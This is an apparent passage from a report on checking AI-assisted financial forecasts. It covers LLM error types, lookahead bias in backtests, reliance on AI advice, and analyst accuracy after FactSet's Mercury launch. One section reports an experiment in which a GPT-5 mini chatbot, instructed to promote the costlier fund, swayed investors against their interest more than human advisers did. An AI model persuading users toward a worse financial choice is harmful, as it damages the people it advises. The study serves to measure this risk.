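| Finding data | Accounts of Amadeus Fire AG in an analysis of Amadeus IT Group | Opening the source |
| Interpreting data | A low price-to-book ratio counted as a bad sign | Knowing what the ratio means |
| Calculating | A weighted score of 0.71 where the inputs give 0.56 | Recalculating |
| Correcting and explaining | A corrected return on equity in the text, but the old figure in the calculation | Comparing the text with the calculation |

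Some of these errors can be found without a source document. In several answers, the average of two indicators lay outside the range between them, which is impossible. One answer gave every bank the same score of 0.85. A spreadsheet rule can catch both errors, so a firm can run such tests on all its AI output and have reviewers focus on errors that a rule would miss. For example, a model turned a description of a company as "overvalued" into a price-earnings ratio of 22. That number looks normal, so a reviewer would have to look for its source to find that it has none.

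Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call the problem a "fluency trap", because the explanations read well even when the numbers are wrong. They don't publish error rates, which they say depend too much on the prompt and the model. Their classes show what kinds of error to look for, but not which are most common.

They also tested whether correcting the errors improved results. When people reviewed the answers and had the models fix their mistakes, a portfolio based on the scores beat the index by 3.04% a month, compared with 2.24% without review. But across all stocks, the share whose direction the models predicted correctly fell from 57.9% to 57.1%. The results cover only 35 stocks over ten months, and beating an index by 3% a month would be extraordinary for any investor, so luck probably played a large part. Some reviews also continued past the first trading day of the month, when reviewers could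 have seen how prices were moving. Review probably made the reasoning sounder, but the evidence that it improved the forecasts is weak.

### Why backtests overstate an AI's skill

Firms often use backtests to choose an AI system and decide how closely to check it. In a backtest, they ask the system to forecast past periods and compare its answers with the known outcomes, but an LLM's training text may already contain those outcomes.

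*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives an example from July 2020, when a headline announced that Kodak's shares had tripled on a loan to make drug ingredients. Asked whether this was good or bad for the share price, an LLM answered "good" with a confidence of 1.0. The shares rose 318% the next day. The model may have worked out that the loan was good news, or its training text may have included reports of the surge, and the answer would be the same either way. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues estimate how likely each prompt is to have appeared in the training text. If a model is more accurate on the prompts that probably appeared there, part of its apparent skill comes from memory.

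An AI system can recall known outcomes when it is tested on past data, but not when an analyst uses it for live forecasts, so any accuracy that came from recall is lost. This could affect the finding that GPT-4 predicted the direction of earnings changes correctly in 60% of cases, against 53% for analysts. If GPT-4 recalled the right answer for 15% of the companies and only matched the analysts' accuracy on the rest, it would still score about 60%.

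Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev anticipated this objection in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-4 standardised financial statements without company names and conclude that its predictions don't come from memory. GPT-4 also did about as well as a machine-learning model trained for the task, which makes its 60% accuracy believable.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that hiding names did not reliably stop LLMs from recalling outcomes, and neither did telling them to ignore anything after a certain date. A model can sometimes identify a company from the remaining details. This may be less of a problem for Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev's study, because a bare table of figures reveals less than a news article with the name removed, and it doesn't show that their result is wrong. The most reliable test uses only outcomes from after the model's knowledge cutoff,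 the date its training data ends.

Li, Tu and Zhou (2024) used 7,114 earnings press releases, including some from after the cutoff, and did not reproduce the advantage over analysts. GPT-4 Turbo predicted the direction of earnings correctly in 49.3% of cases, compared with 71.1% for analysts. Analysts scored 18 points higher here than in the other study, so the two tests must differ in difficulty or in how they define a correct answer. Even so, beating analysts in one test doesn't justify a lighter review when the model did no better than a coin toss in another.

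A backtest can overstate how well a model's output predicts returns, even if the model never makes a forecast. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to score the tone of earnings calls, then used the scores to predict stock returns. Half the prompts included one extra sentence explaining what the scores were for. The scores from those prompts were better at predicting returns from before the model's knowledge cutoff, but not returns from after it. A vendor could therefore report a misleadingly strong backtest of a "neutral" scoring tool without meaning to.

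Tests on live forecasts avoid the problem, but their results conflict. *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?* (Pan, Cui and Yang, 2026) recorded forecasts from Google's Gemini Deep Research before the outcomes were known. Gemini predicted the direction of stocks no better than chance over any period tested, and portfolios based on its forecasts did worse than the index. Its outlook followed the tone of its sources, and that tone didn't predict returns. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's forecasts were also live and beat the index, but they covered far too few stocks for a firm to rely on the result. A buyer can at least ask a vendor for the model's cutoff date and its accuracy since then.

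### Whether the output gives any warning

The simplest way to choose what to check, asking the AI how sure it is, doesn't seem to work for LLM forecasts. GPT-4o gave its stock rankings an average confidence of 0.73, and Chen and colleagues found that taking its confidence into account didn't improve accuracy. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's confidence didn't drop for releases after its knowledge cutoff, whose results it couldn't have memorised.

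An LLM generates a confidence score such as 0.8 the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that answers with that score are right 80% of the time. The scores in Choi and Xie's bookkeeping study may have been a better guide, because the software's makers can test them against thousands of corrected entries. A firm shouldn't assume that a confidence score on an earnings forecast is as good a guide as those scores.

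How the model arrived at its forecast is more informative. Li and colleagues combined visible features of how GPT-4 Turbo processed each press release into a reliability score from 0 to 7. Average forecast error fell from 0.13 at the low end of the scale to 0.03 at the high end. A reviewer could have known the score before the company reported its earnings.

To use this result, a reviewer would sort the forecasts by score and check the lowest-scoring ones first. The score may not suit another model or another kind of forecast, but a firm can build its own. Its software could record whether the AI used the latest filing, whether each figure in the answer appears in that filing, and whether the forecast stays the same on a second run. After a few quarters, the firm can see which of these features were associated with large errors.

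Suppose a team has 200 forecasts and time to check 40. It might check the 30 with the lowest scores and 10 chosen at random from the rest. If the random 10 contain as many errors as the low-scoring 30, the score isn't identifying the forecasts most likely to be wrong. The team should also consider what depends on each forecast, since a doubtful figure for a company the fund doesn't own can wait.

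Disagreement between models is another useful signal. The gap between ChatGPT and DeepSeek pointed to news that ChatGPT lacked, and differences between two summaries of a filing can show where one of them left out a caveat. Agreement is a much weaker signal, because two models, or two runs of the same model, can easily make the same mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extrapolated from past market returns almost exactly as GPT-4o did, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.74.

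### Findings that rest on older models

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev used GPT-4, and Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o and found similar results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cao, Wang and Yi compared ChatGPT 4.1 with DeepSeek R1. Lee and colleagues used newer models, but small and cheap ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, and a larger model might keep more of the context. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for the system a reviewer uses.

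Some errors have probably become rarer. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw arithmetic improve and invented figures become less common over the ten months they studied, although all four classes of error were still present in January 2026. The bias about Chinese companies may shrink if the model searches Chinese sources on the web. Extrapolation could last longer, because models from three developers shared it and better prompts did little to reduce it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, propose training the model further on suitable examples instead. A firm that uses an ordinary chatbot can't easily do this.

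But newer models make memorisation harder to rule out. They usually have later knowledge cutoffs, which leave fewer past outcomes for testing them fairly. A model released last month has almost no record of predicting outcomes it couldn't have memorised. A firm that switches to such a model should check a larger share of the model's forecasts until that record exists, even if the old model's record justified a lighter review.

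## Forming an independent estimate before seeing the AI's

A reviewer checking a forecast closely can read the AI's figure straight away or write down their own first. Reading the AI's figure first is quicker, and its output may include something the reviewer hadn't thought of. But the figure can anchor the reviewer's own estimate. If several analysts start from the same AI figure, the firm also loses independent estimates it could have combined.

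A reviewer who estimates first can see how far their figure is from the AI's and ask why. But they may instead anchor on their own number. Most experiments on reliance ask for a first estimate, so they show what happens after people commit to a number. Few include a comparison group that sees the AI's answer first.

### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (*Harvard Business Review*), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Each participant made a private forecast after looking at a chart of the recent price, which had risen a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and everyone gave a revised forecast. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse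 at stock picking*, reports how the forecasts changed.

| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up by about $5.11 | Down by about $2.20 |
| Forecasts with decimals, as a sign of overconfidence | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy compared with their own first forecast | Worse | Better |

The result for accuracy is weaker than it looks because everyone forecast the same stock over the same month, so there was only one outcome. Suppose that both groups' first forecasts had averaged $140. The ChatGPT group would have moved to about $145 and the peer group to about $138. The ChatGPT group would then look worse if the price came in at $130 and better if it came in at $150, even though its reasoning was the same. Having 300 participants makes the average change in the forecasts more certain, but the forecasts are still tested against a single price.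 Discussion may have helped in a way that depends less on luck, because people who hear each other's forecasts tend to drop the most extreme ones, but only a study with many stocks and many months could show this.

The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its estimates without AI or discussion, so some of the change within each group might have happened anyway. The gap of about $7.31 between the two groups is still good evidence that consulting ChatGPT and talking to peers had different effects. But the ChatGPT users worked alone, so the lack of conversation may have hurt them as much as the AI did. Parra-Moyano and colleagues sensibly recommend combining AI with discussion, but neither group did both.

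Counting decimal places is also a rough way to measure confidence. An executive who copied $142.37 from ChatGPT's answer would count as overconfident without feeling any surer. Asking each person for a range would have been a better test.

The upward shift itself is believable. This version of ChatGPT had no live market data, and GPT-4o strongly extrapolated recent returns in Chen and colleagues' tests. The researchers also suggest that ChatGPT lacked the wariness people feel about a steep price chart, and that its detailed, confident answers impressed the executives. An experiment with two groups can't separate these explanations.

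All the executives in the ChatGPT group made their own forecasts before consulting it, but on average they still changed them afterward. A first estimate therefore doesn't stop an AI's answer from changing people's minds. It may have limited how much the executives changed their forecasts, but the experiment had no group that consulted ChatGPT without forecasting first.

### How far people move after a first estimate

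A study without a control group can instead compare people who receive opposite advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees with workplace pensions in South Korea to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each employee then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, either aggressive or conservative, and could revise their choice.

Most of them (81%) did revise. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. If the aggressive recommendation had put 50 percentage points more into shares than the conservative one, the two groups would have ended up about 18 points apart. The advice changed how much risk people took but made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratio, which measures expected return relative to risk.

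In their forecasting experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri estimated the weight people gave to a "personal" AI's advice at 0.55 when they pooled the forecasts. The weight was 0.41 when they instead calculated how far each revision moved, leaving out cases where the advice was close to the first forecast. Whether people moved more or less than halfway towards the advice therefore depends on the calculation. By the second method, a human expert's advice had a weight of 0.44, almost the same as the AI's. The final forecasts were more accurate on average in every part of the experiment, so a firm shouldn't try to prevent people from moving towards advice.

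### Investors who discount forecasts labelled as AI

Some people give AI forecasts less weight than human ones. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 US participants in total. In the largest, 1,800 people with investment experience first said what return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year, and their average answer was 8.3%. They then read a forecast of 5%, which the researchers attributed to Goldman Sachs analysts, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI tools, or to an advanced AI model. The forecast and its reasoning were the same in every version.

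Investors moved their estimates roughly halfway towards the forecast on average, but significantly less if they thought the analysts had used AI. They also rated forecasts involving AI as less credible. In a follow-up experiment, naming ChatGPT as the source didn't restore trust. In another, people read the forecast before learning its source, and the AI forecast lost credibility once they found out.

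The bank's analysts and the AI model differed both in the type of forecaster and in whether a famous bank's name was attached. The comparison between analysts with and without AI is fairer, since both versions name Goldman Sachs. Even in that comparison, the label accounted for only part of the effect. According to Money Management, Stradi and Verdickt concluded that a forecast's content is more likely to prompt a reaction than its source.

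Another of the experiments offers tentative evidence that investors preferred a forecast from "ordinary least squares", a standard regression method, to one from a method with a more complex-sounding name. One of the alternatives was the "Best Linear Unbiased Estimator", which describes ordinary least squares under the usual assumptions. If the result holds up, some investors were reacting to a method's name rather than the method itself.

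Whether this counts as under-reliance depends on whether the advice was good. The S&P 500 rose by roughly 15% in the year after the main experiment, so a typical investor who stuck to 8% made a more accurate forecast than one who moved to 5%. Investors can therefore discount advice for a poor reason and still end up with a better forecast. But this is only one outcome, like the single Nvidia price, and it doesn't show that distrusting AI is wise.

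### The older dispute over algorithm aversion

Well before ChatGPT, researchers disagreed about whether people resist algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 (Tse et al., 2024). In their experiments, people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". Their participants estimated people's weight, forecast how songs would rank and predicted how attractive others would find someone. Given a choice, they preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's. The researchers also argued that some of the earlier "aversion" might be a reluctance to take advice from anyone.

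If a firm measures reliance and finds that an analyst moves only 30% of the way from their own estimates towards AI forecasts, a manager may conclude that the analyst distrusts AI. But the analyst may treat a colleague's forecasts the same way, because people usually move less than halfway towards any advice. The manager would need to know how the analyst responds to human advice of similar quality before blaming algorithm aversion.

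### Advice from a banker who has used AI

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied finance professionals and their customers at a large German savings bank in 2021. The AI was a neural network, not an LLM, that predicted whether personal loans would default. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each judged ten loans. They rated each loan's risk on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest, then did both again after seeing the AI's risk rating.

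The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about what the rating meant. The bankers moved towards the AI but kept much of their own judgment. Their final risk ratings still differed from the AI's by almost one level on average, and their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases.

The bankers' final recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. The recommendations were yes-or-no decisions, so whenever a banker disagreed with the AI, one of them was right. The figures therefore imply that the bankers corrected an AI error in about one case in seven and replaced a correct AI recommendation with a wrong one in about one case in six, so their independent judgment seems to have introduced about as many errors as it caught. With only 270 judgments of 24 loans, the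 true balance could easily be somewhat better or worse.

The researchers then gave the advice to the bank's customers, who had already made their own first decisions. They told some customers that the advice came from the AI and others that it came from a banker working with AI. A third group received the banker's advice without learning about the AI. After adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, Yang and colleagues found that customers followed the banker with AI 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI alone. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed the banker with AI 79% of the time and the AI alone 68% of the time.

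Hiding the AI made no significant difference, so customers don't seem to have expected a banker and an AI to be more accurate together. The effect appeared mainly for riskier loans. In a later online version with 87 participants, the researchers gave both groups the same advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. People again followed the banker with AI more often (71% to 65%), but the gap was only borderline significant before statistical adjustment. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to emotional trust in a human adviser.

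The extra trust helped the customers because most of the advice was good, but Yang and colleagues warn that it could hurt them if the AI were unreliable. Inside a firm, a portfolio manager may likewise follow an AI forecast more readily when it comes from an analyst than when it comes straight from the software, even if the analyst has barely looked at it.

### A chatbot that promoted the worse fund

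Customers at the savings bank read a short recommendation, whereas Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, let online investors talk to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The investors were choosing between two funds for a regular sum of virtual money, and the researchers had told the chatbot to promote one of them. Both funds tracked the same index, but one always left the investor with less because of its fees.

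For example, suppose Fund A takes $1 from each payment and 5% of the final value, while Fund B takes $4 and 1%. Before any growth, an investor who pays in $100 each time keeps (100 − 1) × 0.95 = $94.05 of each payment in Fund A and (100 − 4) × 0.99 = $95.04 in Fund B. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so Fund B leaves the investor with more however the index performs. With payments of $50, Fund A is better, leaving $46.55 against $45.54. One fund is therefore better for any given payment, although the choice looks like a trade-off.

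People whose chatbot promoted the better fund chose it 23.6 percentage points more often than people who had no advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, people chose the better one 29.3 points less often than those without advice. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice didn't noticeably weaken its influence.

Lay human advisers with an incentive to promote one of the funds also swayed people, but less than the bank's chatbot, which was 9.9 points more effective at promoting the better fund and 13.6 points more effective at promoting the worse one. People who worked as financial advisers were more effective than the lay advisers but still less effective than the chatbot.

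Greubel and colleagues think the chatbot argued more persuasively than the humans. It used much the same arguments and sent a similar number of messages, though longer ones. Conversations that scored higher for persuasiveness were more successful. But GPT-5 mini gave those scores, and it may give higher scores to writing like its own.

An analyst's forecasting tool doesn't usually have instructions to promote the wrong answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often AI misleads people at work. It does show how much a wrong answer can sway people when the AI argues for it. The participants could have worked out the right answer with the calculation above before opening the chat. Many questions in a company forecast are harder to answer in advance, but some are just as easy, such as whether a revenue figure would require more output than the factory can produce.

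### Why the results differ

Experiments that compare AI with human advice have reached every possible answer.

| Experiment | Comparison | Which had more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Stradi and Verdickt | Analysts without AI or with AI | Analysts without AI |
| Yang and colleagues | Banker with AI or AI alone | Banker with AI |
| Liu and Sinchaisri | Human expert or personal AI | About equal |
| Merkle (2025), as Greubel and colleagues report it | Financial professional or ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
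| Greubel and colleagues | Human adviser or chatbot, in a chat | Chatbot |

Part of the explanation may be whether people react to a label or to an argument. Stradi and Verdickt changed only the name of the source and kept the text the same, so the AI could not be more convincing. In the fund experiment, the AI wrote its own replies and could answer objections. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) separated wording from labels by showing 285 US adults the same financial recommendations in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community, with labels that didn't always match. The style had more effect than the label on how people judged the message and its safety. Participants gave ratings rather than making decisions, but the ratings are consistent with this explanation. Merkle's result fits less well if participants were mainly responding to ChatGPT's name.

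A person may therefore say they distrust AI and still follow persuasive advice from a chatbot. Someone reviewing a five-page AI research draft is more like the people who chatted about funds than the investors who read two labeled sentences, so a warning that AI wrote the draft probably won't be enough to keep the reviewer's judgment independent.

Seeing mistakes may also affect reliance, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's participants had watched the algorithm err. Finance professionals often see a confident AI forecast months before they can see whether it was wrong. This delay could lead them to rely on the AI too much at first and too little after a bad quarter. But a newer experiment with 900 participants, reported in Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström's *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (2025), casts some doubt on the idea that people punish AI more than humans for errors. Participants reacted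 similarly to streaks of right and wrong predictions from AI and human sources, and performance feedback didn't change how much they relied on one compared with the other.

Expertise has mixed effects too. Logg, Minson and Moore found that experienced professionals relied less on algorithms than lay people did, which protects them from an algorithm's errors but means they benefit less when it is right. In Stradi and Verdickt's study, people who knew more about AI responded more to forecasts from analysts who used it. In an experiment by the consulting firm BCG, people who used GPT-4 for a business problem beyond its ability did 23% worse than those without it, so working in a demanding profession doesn't guarantee that someone will notice when AI can't handle a task.

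Knowing the limits of one's own judgment may help more than experience alone. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the assessments of 68 radiologists. Those with lower ability gained more from AI, and so did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy. A financial analyst who knows which of their forecasts are unreliable might likewise take AI advice only where they need it, though nobody seems to have tested this in finance.

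Very few experiments test how professional analysts or finance managers rely on AI forecasts. The study of 27 bankers comes closest, but they assessed loans, each described by seven facts, rather than companies. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price had business experience, but their jobs did not necessarily involve forecasting share prices. Studies of auditors test a different task, reviewing management's own estimates. A sell-side analyst who has followed ten companies for years may be better than any of these groups at resisting a weak AI forecast, or may be too attached to their own view to accept a strong one.

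### Requiring a first estimate

Testing whether a first estimate helps requires comparing people who make one with people who see the AI's answer immediately. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) made this comparison outside finance, with 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. It tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. One asked for a decision before showing the suggestion, one made people wait for it, and one showed it only on request.

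Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The main comparison combined all three designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which suggests that busy analysts would look for ways around such requirements.

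How much time an independent estimate adds depends on the task. The bankers in Yang and colleagues' study needed about ten minutes to judge ten loans twice, or roughly 30 seconds per judgment, so the first round probably added five minutes or a little more. A full DCF model takes a human expert eight to ten hours, so an analyst who had to build one before opening the AI's version would save almost no time by using AI.

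Before opening the AI's workbook, the analyst could write down next year's revenue growth, the long-term profit margin and the discount rate, with a range for each, instead of building a full model. This might take fifteen minutes for a company the analyst already knows. These assumptions often account for most of the value, so if the AI's figure for one of them is far from the analyst's, the analyst can start verifying there.

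The rule only works if people take the first estimate seriously. An analyst in a hurry can enter last year's growth rate just to see the AI's answer, then adopt the AI's figure anyway. The firm can look for this by keeping the first estimates and checking how many repeat last year's growth rate. It can also compare the first, AI and final figures with the actual results. If the first estimates are consistently worse than the AI's and analysts keep moving their final figures back towards them, the extra step is making the forecasts less accurate as well as taking time.

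## Verifying AI-assisted research when time is short

An analyst who has written down their own assumptions knows which of the AI's figures to check first, but AI can use up the time for checking by producing more material. Li, Shen and colleagues suggest in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* that the difficulty may move from processing information to evaluating what a model produces. In their tests, GPT focused on the narrative in earnings releases much as people do, but this wasn't always accompanied by more accurate forecasts. A reviewer therefore can't judge a forecast by whether the accompanying text covers the right topics.

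If checking one source takes two minutes, a report with 19 sources takes 38 minutes to check and one with 24 takes 48. For an analyst who follows 22 companies and revises each forecast five times a year, the extra ten minutes per report would add only about 18 hours a year. The difference matters more when many companies report their results in the same few weeks. An analyst with five revisions due on one day would need four hours instead of three hours and ten minutes, and some sources will go unchecked if the analyst doesn't have the extra 50 minutes.

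### Richer reports and less accurate forecasts

The two-minute figure is invented, but the other numbers are close to the averages for US sell-side analysts in *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025). The paper examines what happened after 14 December 2023, when the data vendor FactSet launched an LLM tool called Mercury. Analysts can ask Mercury a question in plain English, such as which companies have rising debt, and get an answer with charts from FactSet's databases. It can also build presentations from spreadsheet models.

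The study covers reports from January 2022 to October 2024 that came with a revised earnings forecast. A report on three companies counts three times, so the sample has 46,853 report-company pairs. The reports came from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers, and JPMorgan issued more than a third of them.

Xue and colleagues compared reports that cite FactSet as a data source with reports that don't, before and after the launch. If 2024 had simply been a hard year to forecast, both groups should have got worse, and the comparison would show no effect. The researchers also controlled for lasting differences between analysts and conditions at each company and broker in each year.

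After the launch, the averages for reports citing FactSet rose from 19 to 24 sources, from 24 to 29 topics, and from 8 to 10 analytical methods. Other reports hardly changed. These counts were made with GPT-4o-mini. Two students checked 198 passages and found some mistakes, but error rates did not differ significantly between FactSet reports and the others, so miscounting probably doesn't explain the increase.

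The chance that a report appeared within three days of an earnings announcement also rose by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of about 29%. This gain disappeared when the researchers compared reports within the same month, so the evidence for faster reports is much weaker than the evidence for richer ones.

To measure accuracy, Xue and colleagues took the median error of all forecasts for the same company over the previous 90 days, subtracted the analyst's own error, and divided by the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their spread. For example, if the median error is $0.20, the standard deviation is $0.10 and the analyst is off by $0.15, the score is 0.5. A higher score means the forecast was more accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts.

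By this measure, the scores of reports citing FactSet fell by 0.157 relative to those of other reports. A drop of that size would increase the analyst's error in the example from 15 cents to about 16.6 cents. The average score in the sample was 0.435, probably because newer forecasts can use newer information, so the drop removed about a third of their usual advantage over older ones. Most of these forecasts would still have been more accurate than a typical older one.

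Accuracy trends in the two groups did not detectably differ during 2023. The loss of accuracy was small and uncertain in the first quarter of 2024, then stayed above 0.2 for the rest of the period. Other versions of the analysis also found a loss, but its average size ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 depending on the method.

### The analysts who lost accuracy

Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who had more to do or less help. The table shows how accuracy changed in each group after the launch.

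| Measure of workload | Heavier workload | Lighter workload | Chance of a gap this large if workload made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies followed | −0.174 (many) | +0.044 (few) | 2.9% |
| Team size | −0.191 (small) | −0.020 (large) | 6.9% |
| Forecasts revised that day | −0.205 (two or more companies) | −0.066 (one company) | 9.2% |

None of the changes in the lighter-workload column is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the last column uses one-tailed tests, which test for a gap only in the expected direction and so make significance easier to reach. Even then, two of the three gaps are not significant at the usual 5% level. The three measures also overlap, since an analyst who follows many companies is more likely to revise two forecasts on one day, so they provide weaker support than three independent results would.

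About 62% of the forecasts in that comparison came from days with several revisions. Older research makes the pattern plausible. Xue and colleagues cite Hirshleifer and co-authors (2019), who found that analysts' accuracy falls as they issue more forecasts in a day, and Driskill, Kirk and Tucker (2020), who found that analysts respond more slowly when several of their companies report at once. Analysts had too little attention for their workload before they had AI, and a tool that finds more material could make this worse.

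### A machine given the same information

Another possible explanation is that Mercury supplied bad information. To test this, Xue and colleagues turned each report into 45 counts, such as the number of tables that pointed strongly to higher earnings. They gave these counts, along with the company's financial data and recent consensus forecasts, to a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. If the information had become worse, the model's forecasts should have become worse too.

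The random forest's relative accuracy changed by +0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the analysts' accuracy fell by 0.100 in the same comparison. The random forest also remained accurate on reports from analysts with heavy workloads. Xue and colleagues infer that the information was still good, but that analysts didn't have enough attention to verify it and combine it into one forecast.

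They also checked other explanations. Positive and negative signals in the reports predicted changes in earnings about as well as before. The writing was no more repetitive and no harder to read. The loss wasn't larger in reports published soon after an earnings announcement, as it might have been if analysts were rushing.

The comparison with the random forest has two weaknesses. Xue and colleagues divided the reports into training and test sets at random rather than by date, so the model could learn from results that came after the forecasts it was making, which no analyst could do. This probably affects the random forest's overall lead over the analysts more than the change after the launch, because the model had the same advantage in both periods. The more serious weakness is that the random forest also received the consensus forecast. If it relied mostly on that, its accuracy would have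 stayed steady even if the information in the reports had become worse.

The random forest also received tidy counts, whereas an analyst has to read the report. LLMs can read text, but they can also be given too much of it. *LLMs Limits in Finance* (2025), a webinar summary from the ESSEC-Amundi Chair, describes research by Balogh, Didisheim, Somoza and Tian on LLM forecasts of earnings and of market reactions to news. Accuracy improved as the models received more context, then fell beyond a certain point. So an analyst with too much to read can't rely on giving everything to an LLM.

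Xue and colleagues think conflicting evidence is part of the problem. After the launch, reports citing FactSet contained a greater mix of positive and negative signals, and reports with more mixed signals had less accurate forecasts. But this accounts for very little of the 0.157 loss in accuracy. The measure of mixed signals rose by 0.016, and each one-point increase was associated with a 0.256 fall in accuracy, which implies a loss of about 0.004, less than 3% of the total. The true share could be larger because GPT-4o-mini's labels are rough. Still, the amount of material to check may matter more than how much of it conflicts.

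### A FactSet citation doesn't show that anyone used Mercury

The researchers couldn't see who used Mercury, so they searched each report for source lines naming FactSet. Analysts had used FactSet for ordinary data long before it added AI. By the end of its 2024 financial year, FactSet's preview programme for AI products had a little over 50 clients, including banks, wealth managers and investors. Many of the citations may therefore have nothing to do with AI.

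Xue and colleagues looked for signs of AI in the writing. After the launch, the detection tool GPTZero more often flagged reports that cited FactSet, and the sentences in these reports became more uniformly predictable, which is typical of AI text. Both results are only borderline significant, and a third measure showed no change. The researchers treat the two results as supporting evidence and describe their main result as the effect of exposure to FactSet after it added AI.

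Some analysts who didn't cite FactSet were probably using ChatGPT or another tool. Both kinds of misclassification make the two groups more alike, so the true effect of AI could be larger than the estimate. This holds only if no other difference between the groups changed at the same time.

Before the launch, FactSet's users tended to have shorter careers, work for smaller brokers and have heavier workloads than other analysts. Adjusting for lasting differences between analysts accounts for much of this, but an analyst can also choose a different data source for each report. If analysts began using FactSet for companies in the middle of a complicated merger, for example, those forecasts would have been less accurate even without Mercury. Accuracy didn't fall in reports citing Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ, so an industry-wide cause is unlikely, but analysts may still have changed how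 they used FactSet.

The study's best-known number, a 59% rise in forecast errors (about $0.44 a share), comes from an earlier draft, dated November 2025. A later version instead reports the loss of 0.157 relative to other analysts, and that loss was concentrated among analysts with heavier demands on their attention. The two numbers use different scales, so one can't be converted into the other.

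The later result is more reliable. An error in dollars depends heavily on the company, because a forecast for a company that earns $40 a share can easily miss by more than a forecast for a company that earns $1. The later version compares forecasts for the same company and makes a narrower claim. A manager who sees the 59% figure shouldn't expect AI to increase their team's errors by that much.

### Studies that found more accurate forecasts

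Other research has found gains from AI, including Shanthikumar and Yoo's study of investment banks that invested in it. Xue and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study measured this investment by the banks' AI-related hiring from 2010 to 2019. Most of that period came before LLMs that could draft research, so that AI was quite different from Mercury.

Interviews with analysts helped the researchers develop a two-step explanation. AI speeds up the processing of public information, and analysts then spend the time they save gathering private information. The researchers tested each step with data. Analysts at banks that invested more in AI issued more timely forecasts after companies filed their annual reports, especially once a new format, iXBRL, made filings easier for machines to read. These analysts' forecasts were also bolder and of higher quality, particularly when private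 information was important and accessible.

In interviews, analysts can explain how they use the time that software saves them, which a database of forecasts doesn't record. Researchers can then use the data to check whether the expected pattern holds among analysts who weren't interviewed. For instance, analysts at these banks took part in more earnings calls, which is consistent with using the saved time to gather information.

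Shanthikumar and Yoo also examined Morgan Stanley's launch of AskResearchGPT, an in-house generative AI tool for research, and found results consistent with their main ones. This evidence is closer to current tools, but it comes from one bank, where other changes around the time of the launch could have affected the results.

*Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work* (Grennan and Michaely, 2021) found a similar shift in effort, with analysts more likely to focus on soft skills when more "big data" was available on the companies they covered. These analysts were also more likely to stop covering those companies or leave the profession, and those who left were disproportionately the accurate ones. A bank that adopts a good tool could therefore lose some of the people best able to spot the tool's mistakes.

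In *AI-powered Analysts*, Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang compared brokers by how far they had integrated AI. Analysts at brokers with more AI made more accurate forecasts, and the benefit was greater for analysts with less experience of the company and for companies with more readable disclosures. The researchers attribute much of the gain to AI reducing decision fatigue (the decline in judgment over a long run of decisions) and analysts' tendency to be too optimistic.

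The drop in accuracy that Bertomeu and co-authors found during Italy's ChatGPT ban also suggests that AI had been helping. Xue and colleagues describe the result as a reduced capacity to process information, which also made the market less efficient. Studying the ban has an advantage over the other designs because the government imposed it, so analysts couldn't choose when to stop using ChatGPT.

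### Whether the findings conflict

| Study | AI tool | How the researchers identified AI use | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | FactSet's Mercury | Citation of FactSet in a report | Lower, mainly under heavy workloads |
| Shanthikumar and Yoo | Banks' AI, including AskResearchGPT | The bank's investment or launch | Higher |
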